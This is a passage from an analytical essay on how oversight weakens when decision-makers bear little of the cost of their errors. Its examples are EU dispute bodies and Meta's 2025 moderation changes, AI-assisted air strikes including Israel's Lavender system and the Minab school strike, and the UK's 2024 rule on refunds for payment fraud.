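The dispute bodies provide a second opinion that the platform does not control. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe, which began with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of which were eligible. The table draws on Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

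| Dispute | Eligible | Reviewed with the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a post up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |

Appeals Centre Europe sided with the user in 88% of its decisions, mostly by default because the platform had not sent the disputed content. When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its *Transparency Report* (2025), covering the period to August 2025, states that more than three-quarters of decisions overturned the platform's, including defaults. These rates don't describe moderation as a whole, because people who take a dispute this far usually have a strong case. Campaign groups, for instance, submitted over 1,000 of the reviewed cases about hate speech.

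The rulings do not bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Hundreds of its disputes concerned racist abuse on Instagram around a Liverpool football match. It overturned Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the posts stayed up. Other users have had more success. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude portrait, although it complied with the rules, and restored it about three months after the photographer complained.

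Compliance varies greatly between companies. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work. TikTok ended up handling the content as the body had recommended in almost 90% of cases against it, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% of those against Meta. The law and the fee rules can't account for the difference, since they are the same for both companies.

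The fees are probably too small to matter to a company of Meta's size. Facebook and Instagram accounted for about 10,100 of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes. At a hypothetical fee of €100 each, those would cost Meta about €1 million a year. Meta would also pay the same fee whether or not its decision was right and whether or not it carried out the ruling. A platform can reduce this cost by making fewer mistakes, but also by not telling users that dispute bodies exist. According to the Appeals Centre, platforms have made no progress in informing users, despite a clear legal duty to do so.

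Platforms also lose little by withholding the content. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Platforms say they sometimes cannot find it. When they don't supply it, for whatever reason, the user wins by default without anyone examining whether the suspension was right, and the platform can ignore the decision.

Regulators can impose much larger costs. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, its first fine under the DSA.

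### Meta's change of policy in 2025

Meta faced almost no liability in the United States for removing too much content, but it changed its approach anyway. The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly* reported that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in December 2024 that the company's "error rates are too high". Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that 10% to 20% of the removals, excluding those aimed at spam campaigns, might have been mistakes.

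On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax some policies. It would focus its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations, and rely more on user reports for less severe ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company carried this out. It switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence level required for removal, and in some cases added further layers of review.

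Political pressure probably had a lot to do with it. A few weeks earlier Brendan Carr, Donald Trump's choice to lead the Federal Communications Commission, had written to Meta accusing it of taking part in a "censorship cartel". He warned that the government might review its moderation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On the day of the announcement Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, told Fox News that the incoming president was a defender of free expression, in an interview transcribed by the liberal watchdog Media Matters (2025). In the formula, this pressure raised a, the loss from a wrongful removal, but not b. A company in that position should remove less, whether or not its checking improves.

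Meta then said that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But, as Social Media Today also noted, a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals even if its judgement does not improve. The share of removals that are wrong is therefore a better test of its judgement than the number of wrongful removals.

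| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals that were wrong, Facebook | 10–20% | Not given | Under 10% | About 9% |
| Removals that were wrong, Instagram | 10–20% | Not given | Under 13% | About 8% |
| Views that were of violent or graphic content, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% | 0.19–0.20% | 0.20–0.21% |

The last column comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The first column is a weak baseline because the estimate for late 2024 was a single rough range for the whole company and may not have covered the same kinds of removal as the later figures. The measure is consistent from the third quarter of 2025, after which Instagram improved noticeably and Facebook hardly changed. There may still be a very large number of wrongful removals. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported wrongly removing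 less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on the two platforms, and even 0.01% would be tens of millions of items.

Violent and graphic content roughly tripled as a share of views on Facebook. Some of the early increase came from the new policy, since Meta itself attributed it partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Bullying also rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, though Meta attributed the rise to a spike in sharing in March. Later figures are harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta retrained the reviewers who label its samples, which changed what they counted as a violation, and it attributed the 2026 increase to world events. Most other categories stayed about level, and nudity on Facebook fell in 2026.

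The evidence is consistent with Meta having raised its threshold for removal and improved some of its checking. A higher threshold alone would reduce wrongful removals and let more harmful posts through, as happened with violent content. But it would not obviously explain why nudity on Facebook fell while precision held steady. Meta credits language models with finding nudity that its older systems had missed.

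Political pressure therefore partly took the place of liability, and it worked quickly. Meta acted within weeks of Carr's letter, whereas it has mostly disregarded the European dispute bodies. But the pressure came from people who objected to removals, and it did nothing for people hurt by harmful posts. It could also fade or change direction with the next government.

Outsiders cannot easily check how either group has fared, because all of these figures are Meta's own. The company expects to use language models for more of its reviewing over the next few years, with less human review. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would also use AI to measure how much harmful content remains. If both systems fail to recognize the same kinds of harmful posts, those posts will be missed in review and left out of the count.

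## Remote and AI-assisted air strikes

When a foreign air force bombs a family's house by mistake, the family has almost nobody to appeal to, whereas someone whose post Meta wrongly removes can appeal to the company and, in Europe, to an outside body. The family does not vote in the country that attacked them, its courts will rarely hear their case, and the people who chose the target may be on another continent. The attacking military also holds most of the evidence of the error, including the intelligence file on the target, the aircraft's video and the record of who approved the strike.

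Remote and AI-assisted air strikes combine an enormous harm, H, with a cost share, s, close to zero in the checking condition, s × p × m × H > k. If cost-shifting weakens oversight anywhere, it should do so here. Yet armed forces do spend money on avoiding civilian deaths, and the cost explanation has to account for that too.

### A duty that victims cannot enforce

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if they learn otherwise. If in doubt about a building such as a school, they must presume that it is civilian. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. This standard resembles negligence, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach.

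Victims of these strikes have almost no legal recourse. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for its employees' carelessness, excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case over a drone strike that killed two men in Yemen, ruling that judges could not second-guess the decision to strike. One judge agreed with the result but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke". Israeli law also shields the state from claims over combat and from most claims by residents of Gaza.

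The US military can offer condolence payments at its discretion, without admitting fault. Congress authorised up to $3 million for them in 2020, but the Pentagon paid nothing that year. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) describes how the US-led coalition mistakenly bombed Basim Razzo's home in Mosul, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition offered him $15,000, or $3,750 for each death, and he refused it. US transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that measure, the coalition offered to cover about 0.03% of the cost of each death. Most families receive no offer.

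### How the US military assesses a claim

When an air strike in Syria destroys a house, neighbours may post the names of the dead online. Airwars, a monitoring group based in London, collects such posts and passes them to the US military. The military also receives reports from journalists and its own crews. In the coalition's war against Islamic State, officers first checked whether the coalition had carried out a strike near the reported place and time. If they found none, they closed the case. Otherwise they reviewed video and intelligence to decide whether the strike had more likely than not killed or injured civilians. If so, they called the claim "credible", and a commander could order a fuller investigation.

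This procedure relies on the military's own records at every step. If an officer logged the wrong coordinates, the military's own strike looks like someone else's. Aerial video also doesn't show who is inside a building.

Azmat Khan examined the procedure for the New York Times in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) and a companion article. She analysed 1,311 confidential assessments from Iraq and Syria, which the newspaper had obtained partly by suing, and visited about 100 sites. The military had accepted 216 of the claims as credible. Its investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing. In some cases the command that had approved a strike also assessed it.

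The errors assessors missed were often the most serious. According to the military's records, mistaking civilians for fighters played a part in only 4% of the incidents it accepted. Khan found it to be a major factor at 17% of the sites she visited, and it accounted for nearly a third of the civilian casualties there. In July 2016, for example, US forces bombed houses in the Syrian village of Tokhar, believing they were hitting Islamic State fighters. The military concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians had died among the fighters, but Khan found that the strike had killed more than 120 villagers.

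Her sites were not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole war. *The Uncounted* comes closer to measuring an overall rate. Khan and Gopal surveyed 103 strikes in three areas near Mosul and found that one in five had killed civilians. The coalition's figures implied about one in 157.

A deployer that relied on the official figures would have badly underestimated p, its error rate, and seen little reason to check more. The military had not looked for patterns across its assessments, although doing so would have taken very few resources. This omission fits an organisation with little to lose from its errors, but secrecy and small staffs could also explain it.

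### The 2022 plan and the cuts since 2025

In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake 19 days later, a week after the New York Times published a video investigation. Khan's articles followed in December, and in January 2022 Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, ordered a reform.

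The Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past strikes and advise commanders, and placed specialists in the major commands. It called for planners to learn more about the people and services around a target, and for staff to challenge each other's identification of targets so that they would not see only what they expected. It also called for a common database of assessments and more use of information from outside the military. Congress later wrote the Center into law.

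The reform did not make the military liable to victims. Press exposure and a receptive defense secretary had brought it about, so it was vulnerable once a different secretary took over. Within weeks of Pete Hegseth taking office in January 2025, news organisations were reporting plans to close the Center and the policy office behind the plan. In March 2026 more than 45 senators complained that the Pentagon had hollowed out an office required by law, the Associated Press reported. Their letter said budget and staff cuts had "robbed military commands of crucial resources" for preventing and responding to civilian harm.

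Officials made these cuts deliberately, but the cuts are evidence of politics at least as much as of cost. Hegseth has attacked "stupid rules of engagement" and says he wants to untie the hands of American troops. The Pentagon's low share of the cost of mistakes probably made the cuts easier, since more mistakes would not raise its compensation bill.

### Israel's Lavender system

Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, described an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Abraham's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. They said officers checked a sample of several hundred, judged the system about 90% accurate, and then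 used its lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence in each case.

The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. This check catches a woman whom the system has marked, but not a man who shares a militant's nickname or has inherited his phone. The chance of catching an error, m, would have been close to zero for most of the mistakes the officers described. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants, though the army did not attack everyone on it.

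The Israeli army denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or to predict whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

The two sides therefore agree that the database exists and that it helps intelligence officers find suspected militants. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an Israeli colonel described using machine learning to find Hamas commanders during fighting in 2021. His account is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, though he also said that people made the decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that the army had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, which is close to a figure Abraham's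 sources had given for junior militants. Neither report establishes how long the checks usually took or how often the system was wrong, and the army has not published records that would show either.

If Abraham's sources are right, this case fits unusually well with the idea that oversight weakens when other people suffer for the errors. One of them said that a junior militant was not worth the staff time, and that the army accepted the resulting errors and civilian deaths. Before the war, they said, the army had reserved this kind of targeting for senior commanders, and officers had checked each one at length. A bystander suffers the same harm whoever the target is, so the amount of checking seems to have depended on how much the target mattered to the army. But the army also wanted far more targets than its officers could examine properly, and some officers may simply have trusted the machine,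 as Abraham's sources described treating its output almost as an order.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, though other counts are higher. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. US officials said they used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

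The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website. Amnesty International (2026) concluded that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the base, so the weapons probably hit the building planners had selected.

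The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target, and that the paper's sources thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that a reviewer who didn't compare new satellite photos with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

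Alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform also prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen says that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. If that is right, the alerts worked as they should have, and automation bias poorly describes what the commanders did.

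The part that AI played is still in dispute:

- **Reliance on AI:** Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that Pentagon investigators had named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, together with old intelligence and old satellite images.
- **Maven:** Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to the same report.
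- **Claude:** Anthropic's language model reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. The Decoder credits it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas the New York Times says it helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

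These accounts are compatible if the software processed a wrong label correctly and its speed left people less time to notice the error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, had praised AI tools for reducing work that took hours or days to seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. A slower process might still have missed the school, since its planners would have started from the same database. But a wrong label does more damage when staff can turn a thousand entries into strikes in a day.

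A rough calculation shows how much a check was worth. One known error among about 1,000 targets gives an error rate of at least 0.1%. Suppose that comparing old and new images catches 80% of such errors, and that each would kill 156 people, as this one did. At $13 million per death, each error does about $2 billion of harm, so checking one target prevents an average of $1.6 million of harm. At the rate offered to Razzo, the same check would save the Pentagon about $470 in condolence payments. Most errors would kill far fewer people, but even a thousandth of the $1.6 million would pay for hours of an analyst's time.

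Commanders were probably more worried about delay than about analysts' wages. Delay is a real part of k, the burden of checking, because an enemy missile launcher may fire or move while somebody looks at photographs. It is a weaker excuse for not checking a building that had stood in the same place for years, because analysts could have re-examined it before the war.

The staffing cuts may have contributed too. A former Pentagon official made that connection in Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*, and the school had features visible from the air that could have identified it as civilian. But the label had been wrong for years before Hegseth arrived, and the reforms begun in 2022 hadn't caught it. The cuts better explain why the error wasn't found in the last year than why it occurred.

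### Who has seen the findings

O'Connor reports that by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check what Outlook India described as the results of a Pentagon investigation.

Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. In the third stage, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered that stage, an omission Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

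A separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, delivered a report in April. Central Command kept it and allowed only a few officers to see what the people involved had said. In May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that senators asked in July for the findings within a week.

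A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and needed further study. This more innocent explanation could explain why the Pentagon has not assigned blame, but not why commanders who were still choosing targets could not learn from the interviews. US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. If one in a thousand of the targets struck after the first day had an equally outdated label, that would be 12 more mistakes.

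Officials' fear of what a review would find may be a better explanation. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency carried out the same kind of review of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and its assessment undermined President Trump's claim that they had destroyed Iran's programme. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. An official who remembered that could expect a thorough review to harm his own career, even if it helped others.

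### Distance and care

Critics of remote warfare argue that operators far from their victims and in no danger will take less care. In 2010 Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, warned of a "PlayStation mentality" towards killing. *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (Rutchick and colleagues, 2017) offers some experimental support. It found that people killed more ladybirds, or believed they did, when they operated the killing machine from another room. This laboratory experiment on insects is weak evidence about decisions to kill people, especially decisions made by trained crews with lawyers watching.

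The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued the reverse in *Moral Predators* (2010). A drone crew does not have to shoot first to survive, so it can wait, look again and ask for advice. Fear causes mistakes at close range. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a warship within range of enemy aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Drone crews also seem to be affected by what they do. Otto and Webber (2013) found that American drone pilots had about the same rate of mental health diagnoses as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

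Results in the field have been less encouraging. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, studied classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from 2010 and 2011. He found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. Gaps in training may explain much of the difference, and the two kinds of aircraft may also have flown different missions. In Kabul in 2021, the drone crew was safe and had plenty of time, following the aid worker's car for about eight hours before the strike. The extra hours gave them more footage to misread. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

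Distance therefore makes careful checking possible but does not guarantee it. Operators also need their organisation to give them enough time to look, and Abraham's sources described checks of 20 seconds.

There is better evidence for the argument that militaries take more care when civilian deaths hurt their own war effort. In July 2009 Stanley McChrystal, the American general commanding international forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses because he believed that civilian deaths were helping the Taliban. The United Nations counted 828 civilian deaths caused by international and Afghan government forces in 2008 and 440 in 2010, although the war was intensifying. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra et al., 2010) found that a typical incident in which international forces harmed Afghan civilians led to about six more insurgent attacks in the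 district over the next six weeks. The military's errors led to deaths among its own soldiers, and it took more care without any change in the law.

That harm to the attacker is smaller when an air force attacks a country where it has no troops among the population. The remaining consequences are mostly political, and they can encourage secrecy as well as care. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the Minab findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to O'Connor, Trump has since acknowledged that the war probably contributed to his party's losses. But voters had many reasons to oppose the war besides the strike on the school. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that militaries rarely ask suppliers for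 AI features that would help prevent civilian harm.

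## Payment fraud rules that make the bank pay

The law on disputed payments has put the loss on the bank in some countries and on the customer in others. In the early 1990s, American and British banks worked under opposite rules on disputed cash machine withdrawals. In October 2024, the UK began to require banks to repay most people whom criminals trick into sending money, which raised the banks' share of the cost while their business stayed the same.

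### Phantom withdrawals

Suppose a woman's bank statement shows a cash withdrawal that she says she did not make. The bank's computer recorded her card number and the right PIN, so either the system made a mistake, somebody copied or stole her card, or she is lying. She cannot inspect the bank's records, so the outcome depends largely on what each side has to prove.

In the United States, a court believed a customer over the bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove fraud by the customer. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson wrote in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that British banks denied their systems were ever at fault and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. Some banks took persistent complainers to court for deception, according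 to The Independent's *Lax banks blamed for vanishing cash*.

Anderson argued that this policy made fraud easier. Bank staff could steal from customers with little fear of being caught, because branches turned complainers away. The banks kept no central record of complaints, so they could not monitor patterns of fraud. The one pattern they noticed was that most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, and they misread it. They reasoned that a computer fault would produce errors all over the country, so the customers must have been careless with their cards. But thefts by local branch staff also tended to show up at local machines.

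The banks' stated error rate rose once they had to defend it. In June 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the stated rate rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000 and then one in 34,000, or about 88 errors a day. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000, or 300 a day.

The American rule led to some false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. Anderson credits the rule with encouraging better encryption and the use of video. A bank that must prove who made a withdrawal has more reason to install a camera above its cash machine than one that can blame the customer.

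Anderson's evidence is good evidence that British banks were careless but much weaker evidence that the liability rule made them so. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals and read victims' statements, but he did so while advising the people suing the banks. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) puts the number of people suing at 2,000 and the number of banks at 13. Anderson also listed specific mistakes, such as printing full account numbers on receipts. American banks made mistakes too. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American banks that processed their own transactions had installed the secure hardware that the card networks recommended for protecting PINs.

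In 2006 Anderson and the security researcher Tyler Moore wrote that British banks had spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. They suggested that bank staff grew lazy, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously. The comparison covers only two countries, so differences in their criminals or banking systems could also explain the result.

British banks now fully refund the customer in more than 98% of cases in which someone other than the customer made the payment, according to UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body. Until recently, they had much more freedom to refuse a refund when the customer had made the payment herself.

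### The rule of October 2024

In *authorised push payment* fraud, a criminal persuades someone to send money to an account he controls, perhaps by posing as her bank or advertising goods that don't exist. Her password and security codes are genuine, so ordinary identity checks don't stop the payment. The bank has to detect the fraud from other signs, and it relies heavily on software that scores how risky payments and accounts are.

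Many large banks had already joined a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 its members reimbursed 68% of the money their customers lost, compared with 17% at other firms, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator. The bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing.

Under the new rule, a woman who has lost £5,000 reports it to her own bank, which normally has five business days to repay her. The bank may deduct up to £100, so she gets back at least £4,900. It then recovers half of the cost from the bank that received the money. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, and it has several limits:

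- **Cap:** Banks need not repay more than £85,000 per claim, though more than 99% of reimbursable claims fall below that.
- **Carelessness:** A bank can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, for example by disregarding a relevant warning or failing to report the scam promptly. It cannot do so if she was vulnerable in a way that materially affected her ability to protect herself.
- **Type of payment:** The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, and ordinary disputes with a seller.
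- **Deadline:** The customer must report the scam within 13 months.

In the checking condition, s, the receiving bank's share of the cost, rose from about zero to nearly half of the money lost in a typical covered scam. The equal split gives both banks a reason to act, but neither gets the full benefit of its own checks, because a check that prevents £100 of fraud saves the bank that paid for the check only £50.

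### How the banks responded

Frontier collected data from 23 payment firms and interviewed firms, consumer groups and technology suppliers. It found the largest changes at firms outside the voluntary code and in the monitoring of incoming payments, where liability had risen most. At one firm outside the code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls. The firm then built new machine-learning models, began holding risky payments for review and monitored incoming payments more closely. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

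Firms that had followed the code mostly said the rule had sped up work they were already doing. Firms outside the code had weaker controls to begin with, so some of their improvement was probably catching up. They also faced pressure from regulators over financial crime in general.

Publicity seems to have done much less. From October 2023 the regulator published figures comparing the largest banks on fraud and refunds. Most firms told Frontier that they used the figures for internal comparison, but few mentioned them without prompting. Frontier also found no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly. HMRC did change its Child Benefit checks under public pressure, although it paid almost no compensation. Newspaper stories about wronged families are probably more embarrassing than a table comparing banks.

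The share of victims' losses that banks reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88% for the first 18 months, but that figure leaves out claims the banks judged ineligible. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently. The banks' total reimbursement bill did not change. Frontier found that smaller losses had offset the higher rate.

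### Whether fraud fell

The evaluation and the banks' trade body give opposite answers on losses.

| Source | What it counts | Periods compared | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | UK consumer scams, by date of payment | Year from October 2024, with April to December 2023 | Down 21% |
| UK Finance | All push payment fraud, by date the bank closed the claim | 2025, with 2024 | Up 19% |
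| UK Finance | The same | First half of 2026, with first half of 2025 | Up 22% |

The fall Frontier found is worth £73 million a year. UK Finance (2026) objected that counting by date of payment misses scams that victims discover late. Frontier had included only scams reported within six months, to keep the comparison fair. It replies that UK Finance's figures include older scams, since many claims that banks closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, although that estimate comes from 594 cases handled by one claims company. When Frontier left out investment scams and counted by claim date, the two sources broadly agreed.

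Both objections are sound, so nobody yet knows what has happened to investment fraud since October 2024. The 2026 figures for other scams are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that the number of push payment cases rose by 25% in the first half of the year. Purchase scams made up about 69% of cases. Long reporting delays are unlikely to explain that rise, because buyers usually notice fairly soon when goods fail to arrive. Frontier's data, which end in September 2025, also show small scams increasing again that spring and summer.

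Losses had begun to fall before the rule took effect. They fell 18% to £145 million in the first half of 2024, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026). The consumer group Which? reported in *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) that cases fell by 20% in 2024, a drop UK Finance attributed to better detection and greater public awareness. The regulator had settled the final rules in December 2023, so banks may already have been preparing for them, but the timing alone doesn't show whether their preparations caused the decline or it would have happened anyway.

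Comparing firms gives better evidence. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23% and some made none. Firms with unusually bad figures in 2023 would probably have improved somewhat by chance. But falls of more than half at all five are hard to explain by chance, and these firms also had the most to lose under the rule. The rule therefore probably did reduce fraud in its first year, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

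### Where the cost went next

Some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Consumer losses on international transfers were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. That £39 million increase is more than half the size of the fall Frontier measured. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing in 2023. Which? (2026) also reported a sharp increase in scams that use transfers within a single bank.

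The banks complain that they alone have to pay. UK Finance, their trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that 66% of push payment fraud in 2025 began online and another 17% through phone networks. It wants technology companies to contribute money. The banks would benefit from that, but they have a point, because an online marketplace that carries a fake advertisement loses little when a buyer is cheated and could often have stopped the scam earlier. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform in a trial, detection of fraudulent advertisements improved by 30%.

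Honest customers bear another part of the cost. The rule penalises a bank for letting a scam through but not for stopping a genuine payment, a one-sided penalty like the error charges that US states face over food stamps. In an invented example, blocking an honest £1,000 payment costs the bank £5 in staff time and the customer £50 in trouble, while letting through a £1,000 scam costs the bank £500. By the threshold formula for content moderation, the bank gains by blocking any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being a scam. If the bank bore the full cost of both errors, £55 and £1,000, it would gain by blocking only payments with more than about a 5% chance.

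Because scams are rare, most of the people whom even good software stops will be honest. After the rule began, scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent. A system that could catch 80% of that by holding 0.5% of all the money would hold £5,000 of every £1 million, and about £4,907 of it, or 98%, would belong to honest people. Many of these holds might last only as long as a phone call. But a customer buying a house, or a trader waiting to pay a supplier, could lose much more than £50.

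Receiving banks have a similar reason to freeze accounts. Criminals move stolen money through *mule accounts*, which often belong to other people, and the bank that receives it now owes half of the refund. Frontier found that firms had strengthened their search for mule accounts, sometimes by delaying payments or freezing accounts. An innocent person whose account resembles a mule account may lose access to her wages, and she gets no compensation under the reimbursement rule.

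Complaint figures are weak evidence of how often this happens. Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge* reports almost 3,900 complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service about account closures in one year, up 44%. The ombudsman, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, sided with the customer in 36% of its rulings, compared with less than 30% over the previous three years. But banks close accounts for many reasons besides fraud, and the year was probably 2023-24, before the rule. The figures show that wrongful closures were already a problem and that complaints were rising before the new liability could have contributed.

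MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025* gives a more recent count, of fraud and scam complaints. About 20,000 came from people who had authorised a payment as part of a scam. Those complaints mainly concern money that customers lost, not honest payments that banks stopped. The regulator's public dashboard tracks refunds, claims, the speed of decisions and customers' caution, but it also leaves out how many genuine payments banks block and how many accounts they wrongly freeze.

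Frontier found that the extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments and customers, including people sending money abroad, suspected money mules and people who might be vulnerable. It found no clear sign that people were using bank transfers less. It did not estimate the cost of the inconvenience, which the regulator had predicted would be £6 million to £25 million a year.

That omission affects whether the rule was worth its cost. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so a £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. Subtracting the regulator's estimate of inconvenience changes the range to between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million. Frontier's own estimate, which leaves out inconvenience but allows for late-reported scams and the shift to international fraud, ranges from a loss of £4 million to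 a gain of £8 million. The true benefit could be higher, because fraud might have grown without the rule and because all these figures exclude victims' distress.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

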